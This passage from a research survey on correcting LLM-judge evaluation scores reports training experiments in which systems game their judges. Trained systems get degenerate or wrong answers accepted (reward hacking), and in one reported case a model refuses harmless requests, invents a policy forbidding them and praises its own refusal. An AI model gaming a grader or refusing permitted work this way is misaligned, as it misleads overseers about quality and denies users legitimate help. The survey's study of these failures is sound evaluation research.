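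Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models, using 1,000 random splits and 90% intervals. The raw intervals' coverage depended on whether the judge's errors happened to cancel. They did with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and the intervals nearly always contained Claude Opus 4's win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with GPT-4o-mini judging the same pair, the intervals never contained it. The tuned difference correction produced intervals with close to 90% coverage for every judge and pair.

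Random splitting almost guarantees these results. The labelled tenth and the remaining nine-tenths contain replies from the same models to the same kinds of prompt, with votes from the same population of users. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, meaning that swapping items between the two parts would make no systematic difference. However large the judge's error rates are, they are therefore equal in both parts apart from chance. In effect, the researchers were testing fresh labels, which were already known from theory to be enough. They also showed that the interval formulas, which rely on large-sample approximations, still work with a few dozen labels.

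Optimising a system after collecting the labels breaks exchangeability, because its new outputs differ from the labelled ones. Good coverage under random splits is almost no evidence of good coverage in that case. To test whether labels can be carried over, a study has to use labels from one system to correct the evaluation of another.

The same data contain signs that such a test would be harder to pass. Chen and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini's specificity at 0.74 when Claude Opus 4 was compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 when it was compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.44 with Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on only 20 to 30 votes, so some of the variation is chance.

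Fiedler tested whether labels from one system could be used to correct another's scores, first in simulation. The two simulated systems differed in true score by five points, and Youden's index was 0.3 for the first. When it was also 0.3 for the second, reusing the first system's error rates caused no bias. As the second system's index rose towards 0.6, the bias grew until the corrected comparison had a larger average error and worse coverage than the raw one. The difference correction with separate labels for each system kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

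He then used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, Youden's index on mathematics questions was 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's, so reusing error rates looked safe. For the same judge and models, it was 0.18 and 0.53 on biology questions, the subject where the corrected comparison put the better model far behind. Checking the judge only on mathematics would not have revealed this problem.

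### Five systems, with GPT-5 in place of people

*Causal Judge Evaluation* has the largest benchmark, with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and answers to each from the five systems described earlier (four ordinary Llama variants and one told to be unhelpful). GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, supplied the reference scores. Because GPT-5 scored every answer, the researchers knew each system's true average by that standard.

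They varied the number of prompts and the share with reference scores, and repeated each combination 50 times. The 95% intervals around the raw judge scores never contained the true average. Fitting a function from judge scores to reference scores cut the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the intervals were right only if they also allowed for uncertainty in the fitted function:

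- Treating the function as exact gave coverage of 15% to 52%.
- Refitting it with parts of the labelled sample left out, to estimate its uncertainty, gave 70% to 89%.
- Refitting it on 2,000 random resamples, and adding the average residual on the labelled answers, gave 93% to 99%.

With 1,000 prompts and reference scores for 5% of them, uncertainty in the fitted function accounted for about 90% of the total variance. An interval based only on the number of judged answers therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

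These accuracy and coverage figures leave out the unhelpful system. The ranking results include it, and the correction made less difference to them. Raw scores ranked 91% of system pairs correctly, and the best corrected scores ranked 94% correctly.

Landesberg and Narayan also report that having GPT-5 score all 25,000 answers costs $55, while the judge's scores plus a small labelled sample cost $4.05. The sample's share is $0.55, which pays for 250 reference scores, or 5% of one system's answers. The $4.05 total therefore relies on using one set of labels for all five systems, and it leaves out the cost of checking that this is justified.

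Because GPT-5 is the reference, the coverage figures measure how often the intervals contain GPT-5's average score, which may differ from the average that people would give. The judge, GPT-4.1 nano, comes from the same company as GPT-5, and the two may favour the same kinds of answers. If both overrate a confident wrong answer by the same amount, its residual is zero and the correction misses the error. Such shared errors probably matter little when comparing ordinary Llama variants, but a system trained to score highly with GPT-4.1 nano might well learn to score highly with GPT-5 too.

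### What a deliberately unhelpful system can show

The fitted function passed the mean-transport test on three ordinary variants but failed it on the unhelpful system, with a mean residual of −0.31. All five systems answered the same prompts, so the failure came entirely from the kind of answers the unhelpful system gave. The result also confirms that a function can fail the test, which the three passes alone could not show.

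A system trained to please the judge would be harder to catch than the unhelpful one. The fitted function overrated the unhelpful system but still put it last, at about 0.48, with the others at around 0.75. If the function overrated an optimised system with a true score of 0.50 by the same amount, that system would come first, at 0.81.

The judge would also score the two differently. Answers that are bad on purpose tend to get low scores, which the original system may rarely have received, so the fitted function has little data there. Outside the range of labelled scores, the function stays flat. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a warning when more than 5% of a new system's scores fall outside that range, a check that needs no new labels. The check would probably not flag an optimised system, because its scores would be high, in a range where old labels are plentiful.

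Finally, an error of 0.31 is unusually easy to detect. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible for pass-or-fail labels, a standard test at the 5% level would detect it four times in five with about 13 labels. The same paper also reports a smaller error. GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers to short programming problems by 6.5 points, measured against unit tests, though nobody had trained it to score well with itself as judge. Detecting an error of that size equally often takes about 300 labels, more than the 50 to 200 per system that the paper recommends. With 50 labels, a system could pass the test while the judge overrated it by several points.

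### Small labelled samples

Most teams have only a few dozen labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes PRECISE, a version of the tuned difference correction for search engines. It estimates measures such as precision at 4, the share of the top four results that are relevant. People label individual results, but the measure applies to whole queries, so PRECISE uses the judge's probability that each of the four results is relevant to compute an expected precision for each query. It then corrects the average over queries.

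The test used ESCI, a public collection of shopping queries with human relevance labels. With 30 labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 labelled queries would have given without a judge. Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86, equivalent to about 40 labelled queries. Sonnet's judgements cost $946 and Haiku's cost $79.

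Most of that money was unnecessary, because 3,000 judged queries gave almost the same standard error as 60,000. The variance formula for the tuned correction predicts this: with 100 judged queries for every labelled one, the evaluator already has 99% of the possible gain. Divekar also reports that the estimate's bias fell from 1.04 points with human labels alone to 0.70 with Sonnet and 0.29 with Haiku. But the average of a random human sample has no bias, so the 1.04 must be noise from the experiment, and the differences between these figures probably are too. As with the Arena splits, the method requires the labelled and unlabelled queries to come from the same distribution. (Divekar also used PRECISE to compare versions of a production search system.)

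*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) studies small samples more systematically. Its Python package, evalstats, applies the tuned difference correction to nine common significance tests. In simulations with many combinations of judge bias, noise and sample size, the corrected tests wrongly detected a difference between equally good systems about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

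Tests on raw judge scores reported false differences far more often. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was greatest when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The risk returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. This is probably because, when a judge's scores have little random noise, even a small systematic preference for one system becomes statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at an agreement of 0.81.

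This also happens with real data. Arawjo used 860 essays on four topics by students learning English, all marked by trained raters. The raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models also marked the essays, and their average scores had "substantial" agreement with the raters' scores. But the models' scores did differ significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points out of five and slightly underrated those on another. After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test gave a significant difference 5% of the time.

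The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels per system, and Arawjo advises at least 30. He also advises using a judge only if its squared correlation with human labels, ρ², is at least 0.4. At that value, each human label is as informative as about 1.5 labels without the judge. He considers a judge not worth using if ρ² is below 0.2. In the worked example, optimisation lowered ρ² from 0.50, which meets his recommended minimum, to 0.12, which is below the 0.2 limit.

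Thirty labels may be too few to reveal a rare exploit. If 5% of a system's answers contain a trick that fools the judge, a random sample of 30 includes none of them about one time in five. The residuals then show no sign of the problem, and if the judge and the raters agree on all 30 answers, the estimated uncertainty is zero. For samples with perfect agreement, Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements per system, one in each direction, which widens the interval without moving the estimate.

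One of the evalstats examples comes close to the problem of optimised systems. A fictional student adds style rules to a system prompt so that an AI interview coach writes shorter, plainer feedback. The judge gives longer feedback higher scores, a bias that Arawjo built into the synthetic data. The true improvement from the new prompt is 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge scores the new feedback 0.08 points lower than the old. The judge's agreement with human labels is 0.83, which looks reassuring. The student labels the feedback on 15 random sessions under both prompts, and the corrected improvement is 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Over 60 simulated repetitions, the estimated improvement averaged 0.24 points before correction and 1.46 after.

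Here the prompt moved the outputs away from what the judge scores highly. Optimising the prompt against this judge would instead move them towards longer feedback that scores well without being better. The correction would work equally well in that case, because the student labelled outputs from both versions. If the student had labelled only the old version's feedback and used that correction for both versions, both scores would have shifted by the same amount and the estimated difference would have stayed at −0.08.

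## Training experiments: how optimisation changes a judge's error rates

Several researchers have trained systems against a judge, or used one to select outputs, and then checked the results by a separate standard. In most of these experiments the judge's false-positive rate rose sharply, so a developer can't assume that error rates measured before optimisation still hold afterwards.

Early experiments used reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model because they needed more labels than people could practically supply. They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against those, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. As optimisation continued, the gold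 score rose and then fell, which they called overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a reward model.

In these experiments, the gap between the two scores depended on how far optimisation had gone, so a correction measured early in training would be too small later. But a system can also exploit an error from the start and raise its score with no change in quality, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. More recent experiments with language-model judges mostly show this second pattern.

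### Twelve pairs of system and judge

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (0.5B and 1.5B), on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The only reward was a judge's confidence that the final answer was correct. The judge's weights were fixed, and it saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. The experiments used eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairs of system and judge.

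For each pair, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The table compares the start of training with step 150. Acceptance and accuracy are for 200 held-out problems, marked with the answer key. The false-positive rates are for the system's answers to training problems, and the later rate averages steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | System | Held-out answers accepted | Held-out accuracy | False-positive rate |
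|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.45 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.56 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.27 → 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.36 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.16 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.22 → 0.54 |
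| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.45 → 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.28 → 0.76 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.43 → 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.27 → 0.89 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | not recorded | 0.61 → 0.47 | 0.55 → 0.99 |

In every pair where Wang recorded acceptance, the judge accepted more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. No pair's average accuracy ever rose more than 0.04 above its starting value. The 1B OLMo judge did worst, eventually accepting almost every answer from a system that was right 2% of the time. The 7B Qwen judge did best, but even its false-positive rate nearly tripled on the 0.5B system, whose accuracy had not changed.

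The error rates also changed quickly. The 3B Qwen judge's false-positive rate on the 0.5B system rose from 0.27 to about 0.49 in roughly 17 training steps, or about 1,100 answers. With the 7B judge, the rate took about 49 steps to reach 0.41. Human labels could therefore be out of date within about the first hour of a training run, long before anyone considers the system a new version.

Within each family, the larger judge ended with a lower false-positive rate. Size did not reliably predict the rate across families. On the 0.5B system, judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with rates of 0.47 (Qwen), 0.76 (Llama) and 0.89 (OLMo).

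Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In a sample of 220, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. The accepted wrong answers weren't unusually long, averaging 124 tokens under the 3B Qwen judge, compared with 146 for rejected ones. Grouping the old labels by length, as Lee and colleagues suggest for judges with a length bias, would probably not have helped.

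As a control, Wang repeated the training with the answer key instead of the judge as the reward. The 1.5B system's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The recipe could improve this system, so the judge's reward explains why it didn't improve in the original run. The 0.5B system gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve when trained against the judge may have had nothing to do with the judge. This doesn't affect the finding that false positives rose during training against the judge.

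Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, which would have falsely reassured a developer. For the 0.5B system under the 3B Qwen judge, for example, it rose from 0.24 to 0.39. Wang investigated four of these rises and found that the systems had mostly become more consistent, giving their most likely answer more often when sampling at random. When they always gave their most likely answer, accuracy had not detectably changed. A true score therefore depends on how the system samples its answers, so fresh labels need to come from outputs sampled in the same way as those under evaluation.

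The experiments used small models on one easy kind of task, with two to four training runs per pair. The judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, and the training had no penalty to keep the systems close to their starting point. The program that compared answers with the key also wrongly rejected some correct answers. In a hand check of 300 accepted answers that it had marked wrong, 17 were right, 12 of them from the 1.5B system under the 7B Qwen judge. None of this could explain a rise from 0.27 to 0.86, but larger models, stronger judges and gentler training could give quite different numbers.

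### What the old labels would have reported

Suppose a developer had measured the 3B Qwen judge's error rates on the 0.5B system before training, and reused them at step 150. The true accuracy is then 0.25. If sensitivity is still 0.80, the acceptance rate is

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.86 = 0.845

The misclassification correction with the old false-positive rate, 0.265 before rounding, gives

(0.845 − 0.265) / (0.80 − 0.265) = 1.08

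The difference correction uses the average residual from before training. Accuracy was 0.33 then, and the same error rates imply an acceptance rate of 0.44, so the average residual was −0.11. The corrected estimate is 0.845 − 0.11, or about 0.73. The system is right a quarter of the time, but this correction gives it a score of 73% and the other gives it 108%.

This is an illustration, because it combines accuracy on held-out problems with error rates on training outputs, and Wang fixed sensitivity at 0.80 only at the start. The difference correction can also be calculated from the held-out figures alone, without assuming anything about sensitivity. The old average residual is then 0.33 − 0.57 = −0.24, and the estimate is 0.91 − 0.24 = 0.67. The same calculation for all 11 pairs with recorded acceptance gives estimates 11 to 69 points too high.

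A corrected estimate above 1 means that the judge now accepts a larger share of all answers than it used to accept of the correct ones. Even a perfect system couldn't produce that result if the judge's error rates had stayed the same, so unless the excess is small enough to be sampling error, the old rates no longer apply. Software that clips estimates to the range from 0 to 1 would hide this problem and report a perfect score.

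However, this warning appears only in extreme cases. If sensitivity is constant, the estimate exceeds 1 only when the new false-positive rate is higher than the old sensitivity, which is 0.80 here. That happened in eight of Wang's 12 pairs. In the other four, the estimate is badly wrong but still between 0 and 1.

| Judge | System | Accuracy after training | Estimate from old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
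| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.59 | 0.98 |

If sensitivity had risen to 0.95 during training, the last two estimates would exceed 1, but the first two still wouldn't. The warning is missing for the 7B Qwen judge, which a careful developer would most likely have chosen because it was the most accurate of the eight.

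### Which errors a system learns to exploit

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a system usually exploits only some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which ones. They studied 14 kinds of degenerate answer, such as strings of symbols or bare claims of correctness, that contain no mathematical work. Some judges accepted these answers even though, unlike Wang's judges, they had been given the correct one.

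The prediction multiplies two quantities that a developer can measure before training:

rewarded answers per step = answers per step × share of answers showing the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on the pattern

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers is rewarded about 0.7 times per step, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The system is therefore more likely to learn the first pattern, although the judge is worse at detecting the second.

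To test this, Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in a 1.5B model's fine-tuning data at different rates, then trained the model with reinforcement learning against seven judges. The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of 36 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest predicted reward in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. They also measured how often each score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The false-positive rate alone did so 94% of the time, the model's tendency to write the pattern 85%, and their product 97%.

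A judge's average accuracy correctly predicted whether it would be exploited only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For example, a verifier with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with an accuracy of 0.933, was exploited in one. Average accuracy mostly reflects how a judge handles ordinary answers, and a judge can do very well on those while still accepting a rare kind of nonsense most of the time.

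Labels carried over from the old system can also miss patterns that become common during training. If a pattern makes up 0.3% of the old system's outputs, a random sample of 200 labelled outputs has about a 55% chance of including no example of it, and the pattern barely affects the overall false-positive rate. After training, the same pattern can make up most of the outputs. Labels collected partway through training can also become outdated. In four extra runs, the pattern the judge accepted most often started out rarer. By step 300, it had replaced the pattern that first became dominant in three of those runs.

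All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. Nearly every other answer to a hard problem earns no reward, so a nonsense answer that the judge accepts has more influence on training. Lyu and colleagues calculate that such an answer received about 2.6 times as much weight as it would on an easy problem. A judge that seems safe on easy problems may therefore still be exploited on hard ones.

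The experiment is better evidence about which weakness a system finds than about how often systems find one. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers showed any of the 14 patterns, and runs without planted examples led to no exploitation within 300 steps. The method also covers only patterns that someone has already listed, whereas most of the wrong answers in Wang's runs looked like ordinary solutions.

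### Errors that carry over to other judges

Zhou trained Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The prompt suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After training, the share of test answers that the model accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Acceptance didn't rise in this way when Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, so the cause was the judge's reward and not the training method.

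Zhou then gave the same answers to judges that were not used in training. The last column below shows the estimate a developer would get after training by applying the misclassification correction with each judge's error rates from before training. This estimate should be 0.20 in every row.

| Judge | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Estimate from old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, used in training | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.85 |
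| Qwen3 8B | 0.59 → 0.83 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.42 |

These rates come from one of three training runs. When the acceptance rate is averaged over all three runs, the estimate in the first row is 0.92, and the difference correction gives 0.43. Every value in the table is possible, so none would alert the developer to a problem.

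Changing the judge reduced the error but didn't remove it. The Llama judge did best, but correcting with its error rates from before training would still have given an estimate nearly twice the true score. The Gemma judge, which comes from a different company, did worse than a larger judge from the system's own family, so choosing an unrelated judge did not guarantee a smaller error. Training against all three judges at once raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3 14B, which was not one of the three, accepted 56% of wrong answers before this training and 85% after it.

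Wang found less transfer. Wrong answers that the system had learned to write for the weak 1.5B Qwen judge had little effect on a Llama judge, and those written for the 3B and 7B judges had a moderate effect. Perhaps an answer has to be more generally convincing to get past a stronger judge, but neither study tests this directly.

A judge's acceptance rate can exceed a system's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so a system that is right 90% of the time can't be overrated by more than 10 points. In Zhou's experiments, the gap was 74 points when accuracy was 20%, but 9 to 13 points when the models could reason step by step and were right about 80% of the time. The risk of overrating is greatest on problems near the limit of a system's ability, which are also the problems for which developers most want a judge.

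Chance also affected the results. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both system and judge, the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82 in three runs and didn't rise in the other two. Labels from one training run may therefore be a poor guide to the judge's error rate in another, even if the starting model, judge and training recipe are identical.

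Zhou cut the judge's false-positive rate on the trained system's wrong answers to 0.012 by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the system's. Just telling the judge to recompute the solution had left the rate at 0.72. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem and there is a single final answer to compare. On programming problems, it made a 1.7B judge slightly worse.

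### When the reference standard fails too

Essays, advice and most conversation have no answer key, so researchers often use a stronger model as the standard. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, score about 164,000 replies on a scale of 0 to 9. They used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first and had also been trained on the large model's reasoning. The researchers then trained three chat models against each kind of judge.

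Judges with and without reasoning looked similar before they were used in training. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the large model, the 14B judge without reasoning scored 0.88 and the 4B judge with reasoning scored 0.86. But systems trained against judges without reasoning came to receive almost the maximum score from their own judge while the large model's scores for them fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Systems trained against judges with reasoning received increasingly high scores from both their own judge and the large model.

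Liu and colleagues read more than 100 replies from a Llama 3.1 8B system trained against the 4B reasoning judge, and found the same trick for getting high scores in all of them. The system refused harmless requests, invented a policy that forbade them, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. The large model still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and GPT-4.1 as the judge, where the system scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

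Fresh labels from the large model would not have corrected these scores, because the large model also gave the useless refusals high marks. People discovered the problem only by reading the replies. Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark has the same risk, since it used GPT-5 in place of people.

None of these training experiments used human labels as its main standard. Wang and Zhou used answer keys, and Zhou also used unit tests for programming problems. Lyu and colleagues used a program that compares final answers with a key, and the program matched a blind hand check on 195 of 200 answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model, and Liu and colleagues used a stronger language model. Persuasive writing doesn't affect an answer key, so the experiments with keys measure the judge's errors cleanly, but they don't show that human raters would have spotted the same mistakes. Zhou cites work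 by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators.

### Selection without training

Choosing among finished answers can change a judge's error rates as much as training does. Zhou had a 1.7B model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judge them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points higher than the unit-test pass rate. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. A developer who still subtracted 20 points would report a pass rate of about 68% instead of 29%. The pool of programs hadn't changed, so reweighting the old labels by each program's chance of selection would have avoided this error.

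A judge can also select replies poorly even when its scores appear to agree well with the reference scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The paper compared these scores with quality scores already stored with the replies, not with new human labels. Across all the replies, the correlation between the two was 0.47, but picking the reply with the highest judge score captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random choice. The judge picked the best reply 32% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

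This happens because some prompts get better replies than others, whichever system answers. These differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the stored scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. A judge that recognises these differences will correlate well with the reference overall, but selection requires it to rank replies to the same prompt. With each prompt's average removed, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also gave both replies the same score in about 67% of comparisons, so the choice between them was random.

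The two uses of a judge therefore depend on different correlations. The overall correlation determines how much the judge helps when estimating a system's average score from fresh random labels. At 0.47, each label gives about as much precision as 1.28 labels would without the judge. The overall correlation is a much weaker guide to whether the judge can choose between candidates.

Stronger judges did better in a smaller comparison of 500 prompts. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the possible gain, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 19%. Asking the judge to compare replies directly gave mixed results. It raised GPT-5's share of the possible gain from 21% to 61% when choosing between two replies, but in a separate test with four replies, it lowered GPT-4.1 mini's share from 26% to 12%.

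The choice of candidates can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful reply to each set of four ordinary replies, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 67%, even though the judge was no better at telling the ordinary replies apart.

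## Observation: shared tasks, leaderboards and deployed systems

In the training experiments, researchers chose the judge, the system and the amount of optimisation. In shared tasks and commercial products, system builders make these choices for their own reasons, and evaluators score whatever they submit or release. Information retrieval has the best records of such systems, because people and automatic judges have scored the same large groups of them.

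### People and a judge grade the same passages

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly set of shared tasks in which teams run their systems on the same queries and NIST's assessors grade the results. The 2024 conference had a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared human and automatic grades for the retrieved passages.

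Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, each consisting of one system's ranked passages for 301 queries from Bing's search logs. For each query, the organisers pooled the top 20 passages from every run. Grades ranged from 0, for a passage unrelated to the query, to 3, for one that is devoted to the query and answers it. Human assessors graded the whole pool for 27 queries without seeing any automatic grades, and an automatic judge called UMBRELA graded the pools for all 301. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, 2024) describes the judge as an open-source reproduction of Bing's own relevance assessor. The judge gives GPT-4o the query, the passage and the grade definitions.

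Each set of grades produces a ranking of the systems by nDCG@20, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top. Kendall's τ, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the 27 queries that people and the judge had both graded, τ was 0.89, so the two rankings disagreed on five or six pairs in a hundred. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual assessment for scoring whole runs.

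The judge was systematically lenient. On average, the assessors graded 172 passages per query as irrelevant, while UMBRELA graded only 108 as irrelevant. When UMBRELA gave the top grade, the assessors more often gave the next grade down (384 passages) than agreed (263). Such leniency does little harm to a ranking if it is similar for every system. Averaging over queries also improved agreement between the rankings, since τ averaged only 0.55 on single queries.

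High agreement on rankings therefore doesn't require high agreement on individual passages. The following year's track received 36 sets of automatic relevance judgements. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that even the best had agreement fractions of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the human assessors.

The 2024 study also contains a possible sign of anchoring. For some other queries, UMBRELA first removed the passages it labelled irrelevant, and assessors graded the rest. The average per-query τ was 0.62 when assessors didn't see UMBRELA's grades and 0.72 when they did. The two conditions used different queries, which may explain some of the difference.

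### Agreement among the best systems

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed these results for 75 systems. They argue that the 0.89 is high largely because the set includes weak systems, which any evaluator can tell apart from good ones. Researchers mostly reuse a test collection to find out whether a new system beats the best existing ones, so the order of the top systems matters more.

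They also simulated what would happen if every team adopted the judge. They reranked each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new lists once with the same UMBRELA grades and once with human grades. The table gives τ between the two sets of scores.

| Systems compared | As submitted | After reranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
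| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Sampling error, rather than bias in the judge, could explain the weaker agreement in the middle column. The best systems have similar scores, so sampling error would swap more pairs, and there were only 27 queries. Upadhyay and colleagues had no second group of assessors, so nobody knows how well two groups of people would have agreed on the top 20. Agreement also may not weaken in every evaluation. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an automatic method for evaluating long reports, and its agreement with human-based rankings was nearly the same for a subset of high-priority systems as for all of them.

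Some of the figures for reranked systems are also weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the disagreement within the top 20 existed before reranking. The τ of −0.40 is based on only five systems, which form ten pairs, and seven of those pairs were in opposite orders. A random ordering would give a τ at least that low about a quarter of the time.

The scores themselves are more convincing. After reranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades. UMBRELA overrated each system by at least 0.23, and its scores were so near the maximum that they left little room to separate the systems.

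Yet reranking also consistently improved the systems' scores when people did the grading. The team WaterlooClarke submitted two runs to the real track that illustrate both effects. In one, the team reranked the organisers' baseline with a language model's relevance grades, which moved it from 9th to 4th place under human grades and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA's. The team designed the other run to exploit automatic evaluation. It pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a language model compare the best ones in pairs. This run ranked 5th under UMBRELA's grades but 28th under human grades.

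Clarke and Dietz could score the reranked systems with human labels from before the reranking because a passage is equally relevant to a query whichever system returns it. The judge's average error from before the reranking no longer applies, because reranking fills the top places with passages that the judge scores highly. But old labels on individual passages can still give the right score, as in best-of-n selection, as long as people have graded the passages that the new system returns. This is rarely possible with written answers, since a new system will usually write text that nobody has graded.

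### What systems gain from evaluation secrets

Evaluators of written reports often use a list of nuggets, which are facts that a good report should contain. A judge checks which nuggets each report covers. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system's score rises when its builders know parts of such an evaluation.

The study used 19 report requests from NeuCLIR 2024, another TREC track, with ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. For each request, assessors had read the relevant documents and written about 10 to 20 nuggets as questions with answers, without help from a language model. The judge, Auto-ARGUE, used Llama 3.3 70B to check whether each sentence of a report covered a nugget and whether the cited document supported the sentence.

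The system under test, Crucible, borrows the evaluation's method. It writes its own list of nuggets, retrieves 20 documents, extracts sentences that answer each nugget and assembles them into a report with citations. The researchers gave it three kinds of inside knowledge:

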